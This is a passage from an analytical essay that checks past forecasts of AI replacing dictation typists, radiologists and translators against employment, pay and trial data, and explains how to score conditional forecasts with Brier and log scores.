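Google had better data but published little of it. In 2016 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that 20 per cent of searches in the US were voice queries. SISTRIX notes that Google's count included commands such as calling someone or setting an alarm, which few people would call searches. Search Engine Roundtable applied the 20 per cent to all of Google's mobile searches and arrived at 10 billion voice queries a month. Its *Correction* added that the 20 per cent covered only searches in the Android app. According to SISTRIX, Google had released no newer figure three and a half years after the announcement.

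The most useful evidence from this period is a survey that SISTRIX ran twice, because a repeated question can show change. The company collected 26,720 answers in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2017, and 7,620 in the same countries in November 2019. It concluded that voice search use had not grown significantly. The survey can't establish whether half of Baidu's queries came by speech or images in 2019, which was Ng's other forecast, but it is strong evidence against the version of this forecast that marketers applied to their own customers.

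By 2026 dictation was spreading in offices, at least in the technology industry. Business Report's *The next phase of AI at work?* summarises a Wall Street Journal article about tech workers who whisper prompts to AI assistants instead of typing them. Fortune (2026) describes a venture capital firm that has fitted four desks with microphones and uses a dictation app called Wispr Flow. The app is in use at 450 of the 500 largest US companies, and its revenue had reportedly grown by 150 per cent each quarter for a year. That is a 39-fold increase over four quarters, which suggests that revenue was very small at the start. Business Report values the app's maker at $700 million in May, and New Atlas' *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer* gives $2 billion after a later funding round.

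These figures don't measure how much people dictate. A company is counted among the 450 whether ten or ten thousand of its employees use the app, and revenue can grow quickly while nearly everyone still types. To judge Ng's forecast, an evaluator would need to ask the same sample of people every year what share of their messages they dictated.

The office trend matches Ng's forecast in one respect, since tech workers are much closer to the audience he was addressing than the general public is. But he expected people to dictate more because the software would make fewer errors. The new apps also turn rambling speech into polished text, and many users are dictating to AI assistants that did not exist in 2015. If tech workers end up dictating all the time, Ng will have been right about how they would use the software, but fewer errors may explain only part of the change.

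Clinics provide much longer records, because doctors have dictated their notes for decades and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the people who type them up. Medical transcriptionists held close to 100,000 wage and salary jobs in 1999 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2001). The 2012 edition of the Bureau's *Medical Transcriptionists* puts the total at 95,100 in 2010 and projects 100,700 for 2020. The Bureau already knew that software was drafting many of the transcripts and expected this to limit growth, but it thought the rising number of medical tests and procedures would more than make up for it.

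Employment fell instead. Truity's *Medical Transcriptionist*, a copy of a later edition, gives 59,600 jobs in 2021, and the October 2026 version of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists* gives 42,000 in 2025. The fall was steepest in hospitals, which employed roughly 33,000 transcriptionists (35 per cent of the total) in 2010 and fewer than 5,000 (11 per cent) in 2025.

A household survey provides a figure for full-time employees for every year. FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes separate figures for women and men, with those for men in *Employed full time*. Adding the two gives the total for each year.

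| Years | Full-time medical transcriptionists in each year (thousands) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 45, 30, 34, 32, 29 | 34.0 |
| 2016–2020 | 23, 21, 22, 28, 28 | 24.4 |
| 2021–2025 | 27, 18, 24, 23, 21 | 22.6 |

The two records differ on when the decline happened. The Bureau's totals fell by about 4 per cent a year from 2010 to 2021 and by about 8 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, so the decline seems to have sped up. In the household survey, most of the decline came before 2017, and the number has since fluctuated around the low twenties. The survey's sample of transcriptionists is small, so year-to-year changes mean little, but the difference between the first five years and the rest is large. The Bureau's totals offer support for linking the decline to Microsoft's parity claim of October 2016, but the survey offers very little.

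The work also changed. In 2012 the Bureau said that transcriptionists typed from recordings, using a headset and a foot pedal, and often edited drafts produced by software. It now says that they usually edit software drafts and less often type from recordings. Their median pay fell from 97 per cent of the national median in 2010 ($32,900 against $33,840) to 79 per cent in 2025 ($40,410 against $50,980).

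These lost jobs are a poor measure of the outcome Ng forecast, even though speech recognition contributed to them and the data are good. Doctors were already dictating their notes, so software could take over the typist's work without changing how often anyone spoke to a machine instead of using a keyboard. Speech recognition was also not the only cause, since the Bureau noted in 2012 that some healthcare providers were sending transcription abroad to save money. The Bureau's remark in 2026 that doctors can now document their meetings with patients in real time, reducing the need for transcriptionists, is better evidence for Ng's forecast. Some of that documentation replaces typing by the doctors themselves, but employment figures for transcriptionists don't measure how much.

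### Radiology: fewer readings, more radiologists

Hinton's advice implied that the United States would need fewer new radiologists. The number of radiologists is a slow measure of that need, because training is so long that students already in the pipeline could keep the number rising for years after demand had fallen. Pay and vacancies respond sooner. If AI were reducing the need for radiologists while training programmes kept producing them, pay should stagnate and vacancies should disappear.

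Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) collected most of the relevant US figures in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The number of AI products comes from Knowable Magazine.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% | Ten years to 2026 |
| Average salary | $571,000, up 9% in a year | 2025 |
| Open job postings | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days | May 2026 |
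| Case loads | Up 25% | 2018 to early 2025 |
| AI devices cleared for radiology | About three-quarters of 1,400 | Early 2026 |

The number of radiologists and their pay rose together, as one would expect if demand grew faster than supply. The individual figures are weaker than they look. The vacancy count comes from a recruitment platform for radiologists and has no matching figure for 2016, so it shows that there are many vacancies now but not that the number has risen. The 10 per cent is a round figure that an economist gave in an interview. But all the measures suggest strong demand, and an evaluator would need to find large errors in several of them to conclude that the need for radiologists had fallen.

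Vacancies are also a weak measure because the forecast itself could have affected them. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of replacement may discourage medical students and worsen the shortage. If many students had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would now have more unfilled posts even if the need for radiologists had stayed the same, and his forecast would look worse because people had believed it. There's little sign that this happened on a large scale, since radiology remains one of the most competitive specialties to enter.

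None of these measures can show whether AI has taken over any of the work. That requires looking at a specific task, and the best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

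*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. At that rate, 100 examinations need 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings, which is 45 per cent fewer than the 200 needed when two readers check every examination. The trial reported a 44.3 per cent reduction in workload for its first 80,033 women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The same paper gives a reduction of 33.5 per cent for AI-assisted reading in Denmark, so the size of the saving depends on the software and on how a programme uses it.

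The trial's early results suggested that saving work did not cause radiologists to miss more cancers, but they were not conclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises a later analysis, which found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, or 29 per cent more with AI.

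Finding more cancers is an ambiguous result, because some might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it raised the rate by less than 20 per cent, and the top of the confidence interval is just below that limit.

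The trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The press text at ecancer presents the 12 per cent difference as a reduction, but the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18 per cent. The trial did find that AI significantly improved sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent.

Software removed close to half of the readings in one important task, and the results for patients were at least as good. In the United States, meanwhile, the profession grew. The figures come from different countries, and the Swedish saving depends on having a second reader to remove, so a clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram could not save work this way. A radiologist still read every examination in the trial. Even here, then, the later version of Hinton's forecast, that radiologists wouldn't be reading scans any more, did not come true.

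An occupation can grow even as one of its tasks shrinks. Suppose that reading mammograms takes up a tenth of radiologists' time, and AI removes 44 per cent of that work, reducing their total work by 4.4 per cent. If demand for all kinds of imaging then grows by 25 per cent, the total becomes 1.25 × 0.956 = 1.195 times what it was, and hospitals need nearly 20 per cent more radiologists. To keep the number level, AI would have to remove a fifth of all radiologists' work. The tenth is an invented figure, but the calculation shows why neither the trial nor the employment data can replace the other. Testing a forecast that radiologists will do less of a task requires a count of readings, while testing a forecast that hospitals will need fewer radiologists requires data on employment, pay and vacancies.

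### Translation: jobs that did not appear

US government employment figures combine translators, who work with written text, and interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. The forecast reconstructed from Ross and Sima'an concerns standard translation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* projects growing demand for sign-language interpreters on video calls, and these new jobs can hide the loss of translators in the combined total.

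Subject to that caution, the combined figures rose for years and have recently fallen. Two articles in the trade publication Slator, from 2018 and 2025, give the Bureau's earlier figures.

| Year | Jobs, interpreters and translators | Median pay | Pay compared with US median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | $46,120 | 25% above |
| 2023 | 78,300 | $57,090 | About 19% above |
| 2025 | 73,900 | $60,170 | 18% above |

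The number of jobs grew by 15 per cent in seven years and then fell by 6 per cent in two. The Bureau also reports that 32 per cent of these workers were self-employed in 2023 and 28 per cent in 2025, or about 25,100 and 20,700 people. The number of employees stayed at about 53,200. Almost the entire fall was therefore among the self-employed, and an evaluator who looked only at employees would miss it. Because the percentages are rounded, each of these counts could be off by a few hundred, but the number of self-employed people fell by more than 4,000.

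Even if translator employment rose overall, it might have risen faster without machine translation. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two economists at Oxford, tried to estimate the difference by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as a phone app. Adoption, which they measured by regional interest in Google Translate, varied widely between places. Translator employment did worse where adoption was higher.

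That pattern alone could be misleading. Job losses might cause adoption if cities that had lost their translators turned to Google Translate instead. Conversely, immigration could make the harm look smaller than it was by increasing both use of the app and demand for interpreters.

The economists therefore also used an instrumental variable. This is something that affects how much people in a place use the app but has no other connection with translators' jobs there. Call the instrument Z, adoption A and the change in translator employment E. The ordinary comparison estimates the effect of adoption as

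Cov(A, E) / Var(A),

which includes every reason why adoption and employment might move together. The instrumental estimate is

Cov(Z, E) / Cov(Z, A),

which uses only the part of adoption that moves with the instrument. Suppose that places with a high value of the instrument have adoption 10 points higher and translator employment 2 per cent lower than places with a low value. Each point of adoption then costs 0.2 per cent of employment. The result is only as good as the assumption that the instrument affects employment through adoption alone, and no test can fully confirm this. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where machine translation should have no effect. If an effect had appeared there too, something else would probably have been causing it.

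In an essay about the study, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Adding these to the 78,300 jobs the Bureau counted in 2023 gives about 106,000, so machine translation left the occupation roughly a quarter smaller than it would have been. This comparison is rough because the study and the Bureau may count jobs differently.

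The step from local differences to a national total is the least secure part of the estimate, so the direction of the effect is better established than the figure of 28,000. The study compares places with each other, so it can't detect an effect that reached all of them equally. It can also understate the harm because translators work remotely. If a company in Chicago starts using Google Translate and drops a freelancer in Denver, the loss appears in Denver's figures instead of Chicago's. The study could overstate the harm if agencies moved work from places with high adoption to places with low adoption, because it would count jobs that moved as jobs that were never created.

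The study also affects how we interpret the condition. The 2010 app was far worse than a human translator, and nobody claimed parity until 2018. If machine translation was already slowing job growth before then, the outcome began before its condition was met. Comparing the years before and after the parity claim would then understate the effect, because some of it came earlier, and part of the harm would have happened even if machines had never reached parity.

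Llanos-Paredes and Frey also looked at the other half of the forecast, the need to know foreign languages. They found that improvements in machine translation reduced demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Their evidence, according to Frey's essay, comes from millions of job adverts. Adverts asking for these languages became less common where people used machine translation heavily, though the effect was weaker in IT and engineering. This fits Ross's forecast fairly well, since employers who no longer ask for Spanish evidently feel less need of it. The adverts don't show whether his Korean and Mandarin speakers in Brazil still fall back on English.

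The figures above include no comparable estimate for radiology. The number of radiologists grew by 10 per cent, but it might have grown by 15 per cent without AI. This uncertainty makes little difference to the verdict on Hinton, because his advice implied that the need for new radiologists would actually fall. A forecaster who had said only that AI would make demand lower than it would otherwise have been could still be right.

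### Pay, rates and freelance work

Online freelance marketplaces show changes sooner than employment statistics because clients can stop posting work from one day to the next. Google introduced neural machine translation, the technology behind most of the recent improvement, in 2016 and 2017. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* compares the affected translation work on a large online market with other work over the same period and finds that human translators made fewer deals after the change. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that compared language pairs before and after Google switched them to the new system, and reports a fall of 13 to 20 per cent for routine translation.

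ChatGPT brought a further decline. *AI and Jobs* (2023) matched translators with similar freelancers in construction design, whose work was less exposed to ChatGPT, and compared how many jobs each group accepted before and after its release. The number of translation jobs fell by 9.0 per cent relative to the comparison group. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports a larger fall of almost 50 per cent in new translation projects on major online marketplaces in the two years after the release. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes any general decline in online freelancing, and it covers a longer period.

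Many translators have kept their jobs but now do different work for less money. Agencies increasingly produce a machine translation and pay a person to correct it, which the industry calls post-editing. A translator of television subtitles from English to Czech told the Financial Times that one big agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator said agencies in her field had halved their rates per word. Translators also told the newspaper that careful checking can take more effort than translating from scratch, because they must read the original and the machine's version side by side.

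A survey in Quebec suggests that these individual accounts reflect a common pattern. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of the province's professional association in November and December 2025. Respondents commonly complained of losing work, and most of those who answered said that their work was shifting towards post-editing. Of 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 per cent were thinking of it, 52.8 per cent were not, and the rest were undecided. Only 18 per cent of the association's members started the survey, and translators who are worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Most of them translate between English and French, a pair that machine translation handles well.

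Official pay figures look much better than these accounts. Median pay for interpreters and translators rose by 5 per cent in 2024, according to Slator, and in 2025 it was still 18 per cent above the national median. The Bureau's pay data leave out the self-employed, who are most exposed to cuts in rates per minute and per word. If a translator loses a salaried job and starts freelance post-editing at half the old rate, the lower pay is not counted in the median.

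The Financial Times nevertheless reports that translators' typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy. This seems to contradict the Bureau, but both may be right. The Bureau compares medians, and if the newspaper's average is a mean, a small number of very high salaries would pull it well above the median. Translators could then earn more than the median but less than the mean. Their position has worsened in either comparison, since even in the Bureau's figures their lead shrank from 25 per cent in 2016 to 18 per cent.

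News about single employers is often the most striking evidence, but it is the least reliable. The International Monetary Fund cut its language staff from 200 to 50. The language-learning company Duolingo drew headlines in early 2024 when it cut translators, but its chief executive told Planet Money that this affected only 10 per cent of contractors and no full-time employees, and that AI was only part of the reason (Michigan Public, *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*, 2024). Employers that keep their translators don't make the news, so a collection of such stories will exaggerate the decline. The IMF's cut shows that a large institution can manage with far fewer language staff, but an evaluator needs employment data to learn how many institutions have done the same.

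### The same forecast, judged in 2019 and in 2026

In 2019 the translation forecast appeared to have been wrong. Microsoft had announced human parity in translating Chinese–English news the year before, yet the number of US interpreters and translators had grown by 49.4 per cent from 2008 to 2018, according to Michigan Public, and the Bureau was projecting growth of 18 per cent from 2016 to 2026.

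This verdict lasted for several more years, partly because data take time to publish. In April 2023 Lightcast announced in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* that translation apps had not reduced the number of job adverts for language professionals. It drew on *Not lost in translation*, a study for the OECD that covered adverts in ten countries from 2015 to 2019, so even the newest adverts were more than three years old and predated ChatGPT. In June 2024 Michigan Public could still report that employment had grown by 11 per cent from 2020 to 2023. That was accurate, but 2020 was probably a low starting point because it was the first year of the pandemic.

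By late 2026, the Bureau had counted 6 per cent fewer jobs for 2025 than for 2023, and 8 per cent fewer than the 80,300 it had once projected for 2026. The Financial Times calculates that the occupation's share of US employment has fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak. This share can fall while the number of jobs holds steady, if other occupations grow, so it is a more sensitive measure than the count and makes the decline look larger.

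The verdict changed for two reasons, which an evaluator should keep separate. Conditions for translators got worse after 2022, which nobody could have measured in 2019, and researchers later found harm that had already happened by 2019. The effect of Google's neural system on freelancers dates from 2016 and 2017, and Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimate a shortfall in translator jobs that began after 2010. But VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), a summary of their study, only appeared in March 2025. Someone who declared the forecast wrong in 2019 was right that the number of translators had not fallen, but would have been mistaken to conclude that machine translation had no effect on it.

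The sources still disagree about the 2010s. The Financial Times reports that growth in the number of interpreters and translators became very slow around 2010, which is hard to reconcile with growth of 49.4 per cent from 2008 to 2018 unless most of it came in the first two years. The sources probably use different data. The Bureau also changed its methods after 2018, which makes comparisons across that year less reliable. An evaluator should therefore name the data series as well as the measure, and repeat the evaluation later with the same series.

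The current conclusion may also change. The Bureau now projects that the number of interpreters and translators will grow by 2 per cent from 2025 to 2035, because computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. If that is right, the recent fall will be temporary. But the Bureau's projections have missed declines of this kind before. In 2012 it expected the number of medical transcriptionists to grow by 6 per cent in a decade, but by 2021 more than a third of those jobs had gone.

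## Scoring a forecast that has a deadline

A conditional forecast is easiest to score when it gives a probability, its condition has been met and its window has closed. Suppose someone said in 2015 that if capability X arrived, outcome Y would follow within five years with a probability of 0.9. X arrived in 2018, so the window closed in 2023. The Brier score is then 0.01 if Y occurred within the window and 0.81 if it didn't.

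If Y occurred in 2024, the score is still 0.81, because giving credit for a late outcome would in effect remove the deadline. Forecasters who want credit for a near miss can instead give probabilities for several windows in advance. Say an optimist gives Y a probability of 0.5 within three years, 0.8 within five and 0.9 within ten, while a sceptic gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If Y occurs in year six, the optimist's Brier scores are 0.25, 0.64 and 0.01, averaging 0.30, and the sceptic's are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.49, averaging 0.18. The sceptic still does better, but by much less than on the five-year window alone, where the scores are 0.64 and 0.04. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the continuous ranked probability score, which extends this idea to every possible threshold and adds up the Brier scores.

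### Choosing a baseline

Whether 0.81 is a bad score depends on what else a forecaster could reasonably have said at the time. Suppose about three in ten comparable outcomes in the past followed within five years of a comparable capability. Someone who knew only this would have forecast a probability of 0.3, which can serve as the baseline.

| Forecast for Y, given X | Brier, Y occurs | Brier, Y fails | Log, Y occurs | Log, Y fails |
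|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.3 (baseline) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

The 0.9 forecast beats the baseline by 0.48 on the Brier score if Y occurs and loses by 0.72 if Y does not. It therefore does better on average only if Y occurs more than 60 per cent of the time, since 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.72 × 0.4. The break-even point for the Brier score is always halfway between the two forecasts. A forecaster who says 0.9 when the true chance is 0.7 is overconfident but still scores better than the baseline on average.

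The forecasting website Metaculus uses a simpler baseline of 50 per cent. Its *Scores FAQ* describes a Baseline score, derived from the log score, in which higher is better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. The 0.9 forecast would score +85 if Y occurred and −232 if it didn't.

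A baseline of 50 per cent is too easy to beat if most of the outcomes are unlikely, because anyone who says 10 per cent every time will look skilled. Metaculus also has a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. Neither Ng nor Hinton had rivals who gave numbers, so an evaluator has to compare their forecasts with past frequencies instead and defend the choice of comparable cases.

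A track record can look very different depending on the baseline. Ray Kurzweil's is fairly impressive compared with chance, but not compared with his own claim that 86 per cent of his predictions were accurate, which Luu reports in *Futurist predictions*. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a review of his predictions for 2009, points out that these were not simple yes-or-no questions, so even 30 per cent accuracy would be much better than chance. It concludes that he is an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself.

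### Scoring the capability and the consequence separately

Many forecasters say how likely X is as well as what will follow from it. These are different skills. An engineer may be good at predicting what machines will do and poor at predicting how hospitals will respond. The log score can separate the two, because the probability of both events is a product,

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X),

and logarithms turn products into sums:

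−ln P(X and Y) = −ln P(X) − ln P(Y|X).

If X arrives and Y does not follow, the same formula applies with "not Y" in place of Y. For example, a forecaster might give X a probability of 0.2 and Y given X a probability of 0.9. If X then arrives without Y, the penalty is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 for the capability and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for the consequence. The total of 3.91 equals −ln 0.02, where 0.02 is the probability the forecaster gave to X arriving without Y.

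| P(X) | P(Y given X) | Capability penalty | Consequence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

An evaluator who asks only whether X and Y both occurred will miss all this. The forecaster in the top row gave the combination a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. It didn't happen, so the Brier score is 0.18² = 0.03, which is excellent even though the forecaster was badly wrong about both parts. Doubting X kept the combined probability low. The evaluator should therefore score the forecast on which of three outcomes occurred: X with Y, X without Y, or no X. If X never arrives, this forecaster gets a log penalty of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for the capability and none for the consequence, which agrees with treating the conditional as void.

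Brier scores don't add up in this way. An evaluator can still calculate one for each part (0.64 and 0.81 for the top forecaster), but their sum is not the Brier score for all three possibilities.

The economist Robin Hanson proved a related result about betting markets. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market in which anyone can change the current probabilities and is paid based on how accurate the new ones prove. Suppose a trader bets that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday. Under the logarithmic rule, this bet does not change the market's probability of rain on Monday. Hanson showed that no other rule guarantees this when there are three or more possible outcomes, and a conditional forecast has exactly three.

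Separate scores would have helped in the 2016 debate about translation, where nearly all the difference between Sima'an and Waibel would have appeared in the consequence penalty.

Metaculus avoids infinite log penalties by accepting only probabilities from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, which limits the penalty to 6.9. An evaluator of old forecasts can set the same limits if they apply to everyone.

### Forecasts without a number or a deadline

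Few well-known forecasts are precise enough for these calculations. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studied the accuracy of long-range forecasts and found that vague wording can make a forecast difficult or impossible to judge. *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, from the research organisation MITRE, proposes inferring a probability from the forecaster's words.

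The evaluator should list the reasonable readings of the forecast as probabilities, score each one, and report whether the verdict is the same for all of them. For Hinton's forecast, the choice of probability matters little, because nobody could take "completely obvious" to mean 0.3 or less, and any higher probability scores worse than a 0.3 baseline after a miss.

The dates matter much more. The table takes the outcome to be a lower need for new radiologists.

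| When deep learning outdid radiologists | Five-year window | Ten-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, for pneumonia on X-rays | Closed in 2022: miss | Open until 2027 |
| January 2020, for mammograms | Closed in January 2025: miss | Open until January 2030 |
| Not yet across the field in September 2025 | Not started by then | Not started by then |

The forecast has not yet succeeded under any reading. But it counts as a miss only if the evaluator accepts a narrow test for the condition and allows five years for the consequence. A fair report would include both points.

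The verdict on the translation forecast is less robust because it depends on how the evaluator defines the outcome. Suppose the forecast gave a probability of 0.9 that machine translation would reduce the number of translators within five years of Microsoft's parity claim in March 2018. The United States had more interpreters and translators in 2023 than in 2016, so if "reduce" means that the number falls, the forecast scores 0.81. If it means that there are fewer translators than there would have been without machine translation, the forecast succeeds on Llanos-Paredes and Frey's estimate and scores 0.01, though even this success is doubtful because part of the shortfall they found came before 2018. Averaging the two scores would be meaningless, so the evaluator should publish both and say that the forecast was too vague to settle.

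Ng's forecast does not need such a range. Speech recognition had not reached 99 per cent accuracy in the sense he evidently meant, so the forecast is void for now, regardless of how much people use dictation.

Sometimes generous scoring doesn't change the verdict on a set of forecasts. Slashdot reports that 34 volunteers judged 105 statements taken from Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. They rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide about 10 per cent. The success rate is 12 per cent if only the true statements count and 34 per cent if the weakly true and undecided ones count too, so most of the predictions failed either way.

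Metaculus may instead cancel a question that careful forecasters could reasonably have understood in two ways, because some of them would otherwise get a poor score through no fault of their own. That makes sense in a competition, where fairness between contestants matters most. Cancelling is less helpful when people have already acted on a public forecast, because they want to know how wrong it could have been.

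### What one miss shows, and what ten show

A forecaster who says 0.9 expects to be wrong one time in ten, so one miss can't show that the forecast was unreasonable, but it can be evidence for a rival forecast. A miss has a probability of 0.1 if the 0.9 forecast is right and 0.7 if the 0.3 baseline is right, so it is seven times as likely under the baseline. Someone who considered the 0.9 forecast three times as credible as the baseline beforehand should now favour the baseline by 7 to 3. The log scores, 2.30 for the forecast and 0.36 for the baseline, contain the same information, since their difference is the natural logarithm of 7. For a forecast of 0.99 the ratio would be 70, so one miss is much stronger evidence against a forecaster who claims near certainty.

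One success is a poor guide too, because it favours exaggerated forecasts. *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who believes an event has an 80 per cent chance. If the event happens, an honest forecast scores +68 and a forecast of 99 per cent scores +99. If it doesn't happen, the exaggerated forecast scores −564. By this person's own beliefs, the exaggerated forecast will therefore average −34 and the honest one +28, but this difference shows only over a long series of questions.

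Suppose a forecaster made ten conditional forecasts at 0.8 each. All ten conditions arrived, all ten windows have closed, and the outcome followed in four cases. The mean Brier score is

(4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.40.

A constant forecast of 0.4 would have scored (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24, the best possible score for any constant forecast. Since 0.40 = 0.24 + (0.8 − 0.4)², the remaining 0.16 of the forecaster's score came from overconfidence. Nobody could have known in advance that four in ten would succeed, so the comparison with 0.4 is unfair. But a constant forecast of 0.5, which requires no hindsight, would have scored 0.25, also much better than the forecaster's 0.40.

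If the ten cases were independent, the evaluator can be fairly sure that 0.8 was too high, because with a true chance of 0.8 each, the probability of four or fewer successes is only about 0.6 per cent.

It is harder to show that 0.5 was better. Lerch and colleagues describe a standard test for comparing two forecasters, the Diebold–Mariano test. It divides the average difference between their scores by the standard deviation of the differences, then multiplies by the square root of the number of cases. Here the forecaster does better than the constant 0.5 by 0.21 in each success and worse by 0.39 in each failure. The average difference is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the test gives √10 × 0.15 / 0.29, or about 1.6, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. The test is only approximate with ten cases, but its result is reasonable. The forecaster would beat a constant 0.5 if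 the true chance of success were above 0.65, and four successes in ten don't quite rule that out.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent, and technology forecasts often aren't. Ten forecasts about what will follow from better AI may all depend on how quickly organisations adopt new software. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that adoption is fast, giving each outcome a probability of 0.95, and a 20 per cent chance that it is slow, giving each a probability of 0.2. The overall probability of each outcome is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, as the forecaster said. But the chance of four or fewer successes is about 19 per cent, roughly thirty times as high as it would be if the cases were independent, because slow adoption would make most of the forecasts fail together.

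Ten forecasts with one shared cause may provide little more evidence than a single forecast. Metaculus gives tournament questions less weight when they are highly correlated with others. An evaluator of public forecasts can similarly group those that rely on the same assumption and report both the number of groups and the number of forecasts.

### How the forecasts got into the sample

Leaving void forecasts out of the average is a fair way to score a conditional probability, though it may look like cherry-picking. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) points out that, among the cases where X holds, a forecaster gets the best average score under a strictly proper rule by reporting P(Y|X).

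Choosing cases after seeing Y, by contrast, creates what Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after a disaster, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. After the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis, however, gained a reputation for superior foresight.

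Lerch and colleagues used a simulation to show how badly this can mislead. In each of 10,000 cases, the number to be forecast was the sum of a signal and random noise. One simulated forecaster knew the signal and reported it. Another knew nothing and always forecast the average, zero. A third, the "extremist", knew the signal but always added 2.5 to it.

| Simulated forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, largest 5% of results |
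|---|---|---|
| Reports the signal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always says zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the cases that would make the news. Scoring probability forecasts with the log rule produced the same reversal. The reversal disappeared when the signal was strong compared with the noise, so it is mainly a danger in fields where prediction is hard, such as the social effects of technology.

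For conditional forecasts the usual bias runs towards misses. Hinton's remark probably owes much of its fame to the fact that radiologists are still in demand. Suppose a forecaster says 0.8 and is exactly right, so that eight outcomes in ten follow, but a miss is five times as likely as a success to become famous. Among the famous cases, the share of successes is

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.44.

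This perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to be right less than half the time and would get an average Brier score of 0.37, worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. The ten forecasts with four successes would look normal if someone had collected them from articles about failed predictions. Nobody knows how much more famous misses become than successes, so an evaluator can't simply correct for this bias afterwards.

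The remedy is to choose forecasts by their content or where they appeared, before looking at how they turned out. Lerch and colleagues note that grouping forecasts by the forecast itself doesn't cause this problem. An evaluator could take every forecast above 0.8 on a website, or every speaker at a conference. A sample of everyone in the 2016 TAUS debate would include Waibel, who expected people to keep a role in translation, as well as Sima'an, while a sample of articles about the death of the translator would probably leave Waibel out.

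### Conditions that arrive early

Even a complete list of forecasts can mislead if the evaluator scores it too soon. Deadlines pass first for the forecasts whose conditions were met first, and Y may follow less often in those cases. When a capability arrives early, the products, training and laws that people need to use it may not exist yet. The earliest dates also tend to come from the most lenient tests of whether the condition was met. Deep learning outperformed radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 2017, but a system that detects one disease was unlikely to reduce the need for radiologists much.

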